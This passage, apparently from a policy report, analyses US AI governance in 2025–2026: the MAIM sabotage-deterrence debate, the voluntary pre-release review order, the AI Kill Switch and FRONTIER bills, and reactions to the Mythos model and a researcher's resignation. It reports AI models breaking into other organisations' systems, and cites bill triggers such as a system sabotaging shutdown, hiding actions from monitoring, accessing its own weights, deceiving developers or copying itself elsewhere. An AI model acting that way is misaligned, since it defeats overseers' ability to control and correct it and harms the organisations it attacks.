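Within days of the paper's publication, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND raised a different problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that giving up an AI programme leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a government little reason to stop, because it might finish the programme if it carries on, and sabotage would only take away what it would have given up by stopping.

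The threat may be weaker still, because sabotage seldom destroys a whole programme. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Abecassis noted that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. In AI war games, he had often seen the American and Chinese players sabotage each other's projects. The attacks slowed both sides but had not halted development in any game he had seen, though he called this a limited sample.

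If the threat of sabotage is too weak to deter a rival, a state could threaten wider damage. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will suffer even if the plan succeeds. Abecassis concluded that MAIM would have to move from denial to punishment to be a strong enough deterrent, and that this would make it much more dangerous.

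Hendrycks and Khoja say the strategy can be useful even against a country that won't give up. The threat would steer it away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. A country that kept fortifying its laboratories and refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest claim. Slowing a reckless project by a year could be very valuable, but it falls well short of deterring every country from trying.

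Delaney estimated the probability of each step, assuming the United States was in the lead. He thought there was about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. Given that, he saw a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, and the first is open to doubt, since many influential people in China don't expect language models to lead to superintelligence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique by Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that there may also be no reason to attack if the two countries stay within a few months of each other.

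### How good is the nuclear comparison?

The name MAIM recalls MAD (mutual assured destruction), and the paper compares the two directly. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* made a similar comparison for general readers and called superintelligence perhaps the most geopolitically precarious technology since the atomic bomb.

Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, thinks the analogy reverses the logic of MAD. In early 2026, he pointed out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides are supposed to be ready to strike first. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that China apparently couldn't use its long-range missiles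 in an attack that Americans would know was non-nuclear.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe the comparison as a teaching aid and say their argument depends on the particular features of AI. They write that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, or even knowledge of who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter. Their own comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

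Iran is a better model of how sabotage could restrain a rival, but the danger there was lower because Washington could attack Iranian facilities without fearing a nuclear reply. An American strike on China, or a Chinese strike on America, would hit a nuclear-armed country.

Nuclear arsenals also affect how much a state would lose by falling behind in AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, keep its command systems off networks and change its routines, and the attacker can't rehearse the attack under real conditions. If he is right, China could fall far behind and still be safe from invasion, which removes one of its two reasons to attack. The other reason, the risk that the United States loses control of its AI, would remain.

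### Does a doctrine of sabotage invite attack?

The RAND critics feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the country trying to dominate everyone else made the first hostile move. They also suggest that a bid for superintelligence could count as an act of war.

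An American official who uses that argument to justify attacking a Chinese laboratory also gives China a justification for attacking OpenAI. Hendrycks and Khoja would accept this, because mutual vulnerability is the point of MAIM. An administration devoted to American dominance may find it harder to accept, and Hendrycks and his co-authors were in effect telling it that attempting complete dominance would provoke an attack.

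RAND researchers offered alternatives in 2026. Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence capabilities, keep up in AI, and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. It would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, which is the opposite of what MAIM requires. Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the country to avoid disaster however the race turns out, without trying to win it or slow it down.

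The choice between MAIM and resilience depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would give one side absolute power. In that case, no single advance would be worth starting a war over, and good defences are the sensible investment. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a recursion, hardened data centres might protect the project that everyone had most reason to stop. Resilience also does little to prevent a developer from losing control of its AI behind those defences, though it can limit the damage outside.

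Abecassis wanted to keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A foreign government can see a chip factory and would have years to respond. He acknowledged that this line would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits. It is close to the moratorium Yudkowsky had demanded in 2023, and the United States would have to stop as well.

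## Which of the advocates' demands did Washington adopt?

Most of the advocates' demands required an act of Congress, a presidential order or funding, and did not depend on a theory of deterrence, so one can check whether Washington met them. A demand has become binding if anyone who ignores it faces a penalty or loses federal money. It is voluntary if the government has set up a program that nobody has to join, and proposed if it exists only in a bill or a draft. It has been refused if the president or Congress considered and rejected it.

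It also matters whether a binding rule applies to AI companies or only to the government. A law that orders the Pentagon to study advanced AI, for example, requires nothing of OpenAI.

### Bills and plans in 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, the Republican senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Its title used the word "dominance" a month before Trump made dominance national policy, but its contents were close to what safety groups had wanted all year. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers before their release. It lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended without voting on it.

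The AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than many advocates had expected from this administration. In the copy Chiang put online, the plan calls the AI race "America's to win", and Marco Rubio signed it as national security adviser. CAISI was to work with developers of frontier models to test those models for national security risks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to start a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems, and robustness against attack.

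The plan justified this research on the grounds that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes it hard to use advanced AI where lives are at stake. CAISI later justified testing in much the same way. The plan also called for agencies to help AI companies protect their technology from hackers and disloyal employees.

Safety researchers had long wanted public support for work on interpretability and control, so these items were a gain. But the plan listed them as "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies, had no budget of its own, and imposed no duties on developers. It also included a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs, which resembles a request Van Beek had made on behalf of the Future of Life Institute.

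Two months later, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed to make testing compulsory. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers would have to put their most advanced systems through an Energy Department programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for dangers including loss of control. The bill has not become law.

Congress did put one idea from the debate about AGI into law. The defence authorization act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must forecast the path of advanced AI, including AGI, and propose how the armed forces should adopt it and manage the risks. Jim Mitre of RAND had suggested something close to this to senators in March 2025. It was probably easy to grant, because a committee of officials costs little and doesn't restrict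 companies.

### The fight over state laws

Some advocates also wanted Washington to leave state AI laws in place. In April 2025 Brakel criticised AI companies for trying to get federal law to override the states. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that clause, and an attempt to revive it in the annual defence bill failed in the autumn.

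Trump then acted without Congress, telling federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI regulations. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has had to go to court. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, which deals with discrimination by algorithms rather than catastrophic risk.

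More states have meanwhile passed frontier safety laws. Mother Jones describes a California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety problems to the state, and a similar New York law that takes effect in 2027. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring outside audits from 2028. Advocates who wanted compulsory audits in 2024 have won them from a state legislature rather than Congress.

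### A conservative version of the agenda

By the spring of 2026, parts of the safety agenda had support from people close to the president. Mahmood (2026) called new model releases "national security events" in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration. He wanted federal agencies to test frontier models independently and the government to recruit people who understood the results. He also wanted plans for responding to cyberattacks and biological weapons made with the help of AI.

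Mahmood wrote, as bluntly as any safety group, that no major AI company could keep a sophisticated state from stealing its models. He recommended stricter controls on chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing. He also wanted a "toolkit" for tracking and possibly disabling dangerous foreign projects, much like the offensive capabilities that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had requested a year earlier. He thought foreign adversaries should have to prove by technical means that they were not using AI to threaten American lives.

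Mahmood also warned of accidents, saying the potential for "large-scale malfunction" grows as agents take on more important work. But he rejected the "safetyism" and "doomerism" of earlier approaches, and his list contains no licences, liability or limits on development. He also left open whether developers would have to take part in the testing. The Foundation for American Innovation, which organised the June 2026 letter on DNA screening, is another right-leaning body that took up part of the agenda.

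### The order of June 2026

In May 2026 the White House had a draft executive order ready that would have required developers to submit their models for 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump called off the signing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June cut the testing period to 30 days and made submission voluntary.

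The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the review works:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
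3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building falls into this group. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems before others get the model.

The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that gave excellent advice on making a biological virus but was a mediocre hacker would not be covered. CAISI's agreements with developers allow broader testing, but they are also voluntary. The June order also moved the decision about which models are covered from a civilian standards agency to an intelligence agency, a change advocates had not generally requested.

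The order does not let testers delay a model's release, even if they find that the model could shut down a hospital's network. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump thus gave advocates their pre-release testing but, in the same section, explicitly refused what the Center for AI Policy had wanted in 2024.

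Other parts of the order are binding, but they apply to the government. The cybersecurity agency had to issue directives to civilian agencies within 30 days, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs with industry.

### A voluntary review beside a binding power

The administration finished the details of the review by early August 2026 and invited companies to discuss them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It did not publish them. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell what the company had to show. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

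Commentators disagree about whether the review is weaker or stronger than it looks. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that industry observers doubted its force. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) thought taking part might be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refused could attract national security scrutiny. Mother Jones quotes critics who call it a de facto licensing system that lets officials apply unclear standards. One critic, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI, doubted that the administration had the technical staff to write a good standard.

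Another government action in June 2026 supported the lawyers' reading. The Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* identifies the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and says the sponsors of a House bill linked the controls to the models' hacking abilities.

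This was probably the strongest step Washington took against an American developer's product. It resembles Van Beek's proposal to restrict exports of models too dangerous to share, though he wanted a standards agency to choose the models by published criteria. Section 5 of the June order preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so the government keeps this power. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review therefore knows that the government has other ways to delay a release.

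### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Moran had asked witnesses for a red line at the China committee's hearing a year earlier. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). California's Senate Bill 1047 had contained a similar requirement in 2024, and Van Beek had asked for off-switches in 2025.

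The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or accessed its own weights without permission. The department could also issue an order if a system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage.

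The government would have to act through the company, with no switch of its own to turn the system off. It would order milder measures first where possible, such as reducing the system's computing power or disabling one ability. Inspectors could then check that the company had complied. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system offered to outside users. The break-in began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. This gap is serious because developers' most capable models are often ones they have not yet released.

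Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, raised more practical doubts in Mother Jones. He said nobody outside the companies knew whether they could completely shut down their leading models in an emergency, and that he knew of no company that had held the equivalent of a fire drill. He also feared that a model might soon copy itself to other people's servers, where its developer could not shut it down. The bill would help with the first problem by requiring companies to maintain a shutdown ability that officials could inspect, but it would do little about models copying themselves elsewhere.

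### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives the size thresholds, which are based on money over the preceding three years.

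| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
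| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a government-licensed verifier assess its safety measures continuously |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. The definition therefore covers loss of control as well as chemical and biological weapons.

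A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. Fines would be up to $10 million a day for each violation.

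The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer than any other bipartisan bill to the licensing that some groups wanted in 2024, but it would license auditors, and developers would not need permission to release a model. The standard for an auditor's assessment is also fairly lenient. Safety measures are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A model that promised enormous benefits could pass with a considerable chance of disaster.

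The bill covers the Hugging Face break-in better than the AI Kill Switch Act does. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even during a test, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in once it knew about it. Developers would also have to report models that deceive them, except when the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Large developers would have to publish a framework that covers how they protect unpublished weights, which would make security against theft a legal duty.

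In return, states would lose the power to impose new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors present this as protection against a patchwork of state rules and promise continued American leadership. The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it might prevent a repeat of the June export controls on those grounds.

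Neither House bill had received a committee vote by mid-August, according to Mother Jones. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

### From reporting duties to a ban

By September, senators from both parties were working on a bill to make companies test for and report catastrophic dangers, but they had not published a text. Other proposals went well beyond anything the groups had requested in their 2025 submissions, except the Future of Life Institute's proposed moratorium. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The act would ban the release of superintelligence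 and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secure systems and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If any one of these abilities were enough, some existing systems might already qualify. Representative Ro Khanna asked about outside verification at the 2025 hearing. He reportedly plans a bill against models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

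Liability proposals have also returned in a narrower form. A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers, and Trahan has a similar bill. The Future of Life Institute had wanted strict liability for any harm done by the most powerful systems.

### An accord and a new office

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord adopts the idea of outside audits, but no court can enforce it, and advocates had originally wanted audits to be compulsory.

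Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The choice is consistent with treating advanced AI as a security matter, but the appointment does not by itself require developers to do anything.

### Demands and outcomes

The table shows the furthest that each demand had got by early December 2026.

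| Demand | Furthest measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of frontier models | CAISI agreements; review under the June 2026 order | Voluntary |
| Research on interpretability and control | AI Action Plan | Voluntary |
| Planning for AGI | Steering committee in the 2026 defence act | Binding on the Pentagon |
| Protection of model weights | Federal help for companies; FRONTIER Act | Voluntary; a duty is proposed |
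| DNA screening | Conditions on federal life science funding | Binding on recipients; proposed for all sellers |
| Limits on China's access to chips | Export licences, including for some rented computing | Binding, despite large approved sales |
| Incident reporting | Federal guidance; both House bills | Voluntary; a duty is proposed |
| Outside audits | White House accord; FRONTIER Act | Voluntary; a duty is proposed |
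| Off-switches | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed |
| Liability | Bills on hacking by AI agents | Proposed |
| Moratorium on the most dangerous systems | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed |
| Licences or permits before release | Section 3(c) of the June 2026 order | Refused by the president |
| Freedom for states to regulate | Senate vote of July 2025 | Congress refused to block state laws; the president challenges them |

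Washington was most willing to act when it could direct its own agencies or attach conditions to something people already needed from it, such as a research grant or an export licence. It accepted voluntary testing early and repeatedly, but did not generally require developers to prove anything about a model before releasing it. The temporary controls on Anthropic's models are the main exception to this restraint, and they applied to particular products under an existing power.

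Advocates have only partly succeeded in getting model weights protected. Nearly everyone in this debate says China must not steal American models, but no federal law requires frontier developers to meet a security standard against theft. 80,000 Hours thinks Chinese spies may already have more access to some frontier models than the US government does.

The advocates were worse off on compulsory reporting than before the election. After Trump revoked Biden's AI order, no general federal rule required developers to report on the largest models, though bills proposed one.

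### The defence bill and the new Congress

The next chance for binding rules was the defence authorization act for 2027. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by October. Negotiators were still working on the final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. Of the AI measures in the act, the chip bills had the best prospects. Lieu also wanted Congress to pass his kill switch proposal before the session ended.

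The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Those votes would be hard to win for a bill the president opposes, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

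The majorities have already changed what some sponsors are asking for. In November, Trahan published an outline under which the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. According to Lau and colleagues, she would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and might go ahead without Obernolte. The stricter version would please more safety advocates, but losing its Republican author would make a veto harder to overcome. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also leave states free to go further.

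More than two dozen House members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. They plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises one, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

80,000 Hours expects the easiest gains to come from measures both parties already like, including security against theft and perhaps whistleblower protections, incident reporting and kill switches. It suggests funding CAISI's successor through a bill the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. It does not yet see enough votes to override a veto of rules that would slow development.

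Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature, and 80,000 Hours wants company staff to answer questions there under oath, including which models they are training now, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have kept any embarrassing safety tests secret.

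## Was it the framing, the events or public pressure that moved Washington?

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Less than a year and a half later, he signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Advocates had spent the time in between presenting AI risk as a national security problem. During the same period, a developer built an AI model that was unusually good at hacking, and many voters turned against the AI industry. Either development might have moved officials who had never read an advocate's submission, so the advocates' framing may not explain the change in policy.

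### The case that reframing preserved influence

Supporters of the security argument can credit it with keeping advocates and their proposals available until officials wanted them, without claiming that it persuaded the president. In 2025 an expert who spoke of "AI safety" could expect little from the administration, but people who spoke of Chinese theft and biological weapons could still testify to committees on defence and China, and could ask the Commerce Department to keep its testing body. In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon described a similar pattern in American policymaking. A proposal often circulates for years before a problem and a change of political mood give it a chance, so its supporters benefit from keeping it ready.

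CAISI is the best evidence for this. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the government early access to their models, CAISI took on the reviews. If the Commerce Department had closed CAISI in 2025 instead of renaming it, officials would have had to hire specialists and negotiate with the companies from scratch during a scare.

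Policymakers also already had proposals to draw on. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that many of the ideas under discussion in early May had been in Biden's order. The FRONTIER Act reached the House two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill sets out three classes of developer, licensed verifiers and an appeals procedure, so drafting must have begun before the disclosure. Advocates also seem to have had allies inside the government. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who called the June order "a fairly major win for the safety contingent within the Admin". Ball thought the order was a mistake, so he had no reason to flatter that contingent.

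None of this is conclusive. Biden's order would have existed even if no one had reframed its contents, and sympathetic officials may have formed their views without advocates' help. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the Trump administration's first year as "systematically dismantling every meaningful AI safety effort" that the Biden administration had built. This exaggerates, since CAISI survived, but the losses mattered. They included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

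Dave Kasten, another commentator quoted by Transformer, recalled that Anthropic had been using its model Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew about it. Advocates had therefore preserved the testing body without securing early warning, which was much of the reason for having one.

### Leicht's argument that new words would not be enough

The commentator Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) that officials would see through a change of vocabulary. He thought advocates had two advantages in 2023. Politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted experts to explain it, which let the experts attach their own proposals to the explanation. The subject was also so new that advocates could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about big technology companies without having to correct earlier impressions.

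By 2025 both advantages had gone, because officials thought they understood AI and many Republicans associated safety with Biden's regulation. An aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on California's Senate Bill 1047. Leicht imagined a former head of AI safety who goes to Congress as the head of AI security to warn about loss of control. People there soon recognize him, and he then has to explain how security differs from safety, beyond the fact that Republicans like the word "security".

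Leicht described three ways to make politicians give an issue priority. Voters can care enough about it to change their votes, a party can make it part of its platform, or the policy can carry so little political risk that it passes quietly with support from both sides. AI safety had none of these. Voters told pollsters that they approved of regulation but ranked other issues far higher. Republicans punished the cause for its links to Democrats, who did little to defend it. Its demands were also politically risky, because they conflicted with deregulation and seemed to raise the chance of losing a race with China.

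He concluded that bipartisan support "has to be bought". Advocates would have to give up some of their 2023 demands, and simply adding secure data centres and tougher export controls to the old list had not worked. He also warned them not to wait for an accident to change people's minds, since the first serious one might be a catastrophe.

Officials did turn out to be suspicious, as Lutnick's complaint about disguised regulation and the June order's clause against licensing showed. But the record supports Leicht's remedy less well. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund made roughly the concession he had in mind when it moved from safety duties for American developers to chip controls and deterrence. Nine months later, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. Testing before release, an old demand with a new label, got into a presidential order, although only as a voluntary scheme. If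 advocates could win support only by changing their agenda, the chip demand should have done better with the White House than the testing demand.

Officials recognised the testing demand as an old one and still adopted it. Platformer called it "a Biden-era idea" that Trump's "own officials once mocked". The Week's *AI* quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick, who said Trump tends to call things stupid and later find that they were "important and structurally necessary". Leicht can answer that a frightening model changed the officials' minds, which would support his view that the wording had done little. It would also mean that advocates got the warning he had told them not to count on, and that it came without a catastrophe.

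He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, because by September 2026 House Democrats were discussing a select committee on AI with their leader.

### From Mythos to the flurry in Congress

The order of dates in 2026 is the main evidence that events were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Washington did |
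|---|---|---|
| By early May | Anthropic had let about 50 companies try Claude Mythos Preview | The White House opposed extending access to 120 companies, and officials discussed reviewing new models before release |
| 21 May to 2 June | Former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures reportedly called Trump | Trump postponed a broader order, then signed the voluntary one |
| June | Anthropic brought out Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The Commerce Department restricted both models, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June |
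| Late July | OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems | House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 8–9 September | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning | Members of both parties called for laws, hearings or talks with China |
| 12–14 September | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more safeguards | Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president |
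| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House accord | Trump signed it with them |

Platformer attributed the change of tone in May to Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to exploit software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. The National Security Agency was already using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The column's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but others gave similar accounts. Fortune (2026) described a wider shift in Washington towards seeing frontier AI as a matter of cyberwarfare and infrastructure security, with the uproar over Mythos as part of the background.

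The White House had no legal authority to stop Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had also set no thresholds, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored its request. This improvisation suggests that officials were reacting to a surprise rather than carrying out a plan that advocates had given them.

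Observers disagree about how far the administration moved. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the June order and a national security memorandum that followed four days later. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that worry about Mythos had done "very little" to change the overall approach. When the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's newer models, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the policy "volatile". Officials clearly no longer dismissed frontier AI risk as fantasy, but they had not settled on a response.

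Mythos also can't fully explain the order. Sacks had long dismissed AI safety campaigners as a "doomer industrial complex", and The Week lists his departure from his White House post in March among the causes of the change. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that calls from Sacks and others then reportedly led Trump to postpone signing a broader version. The Next Web reported that this draft would have made testing compulsory, while CSIS says testing was voluntary in that version too. Either way, Mythos's capabilities did not change between 21 May and 2 June, so lobbying probably explains why the order was narrowed.

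The order's scope is stronger evidence against the advocates' influence. Advocates and officials agreed most about the danger of biological weapons, yet the order's threshold covers only hacking. The order Trump signed looks much like a response to Mythos, whereas an order based on the advocates' submissions would probably have covered biology too.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematician who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large model. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, two months before his shares would have begun to vest. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning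 about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Lawmakers reacted within a day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said on television that he had read the whole thread and called AI a "catastrophic risk", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The Wall Street Journal counted dozens of lawmakers with proposals, in a report that Hindustan Times ran as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna wanted a federal regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China on guardrails and testing.

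Coxon said that AI might kill everyone, and did not talk about Chinese spies or biological weapons. The Center for AI Safety had said roughly the same in 2023, and many advocates had avoided saying it to this administration. Congress's fastest reaction yet to AI risk therefore followed the older message. But the security argument had made several of the proposed remedies familiar. Senator Amy Klobuchar, for example, was working on a bill about nuclear and biological threats, under which developers would test their models with government experts.

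Coxon's effect is hard to separate from that of earlier events. A profile reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* says he "lit a match" to a pile of earlier developments. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* notes that the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by its models. Representative Ted Lieu called the resignation "exhibit number 739" for his kill switch bill.

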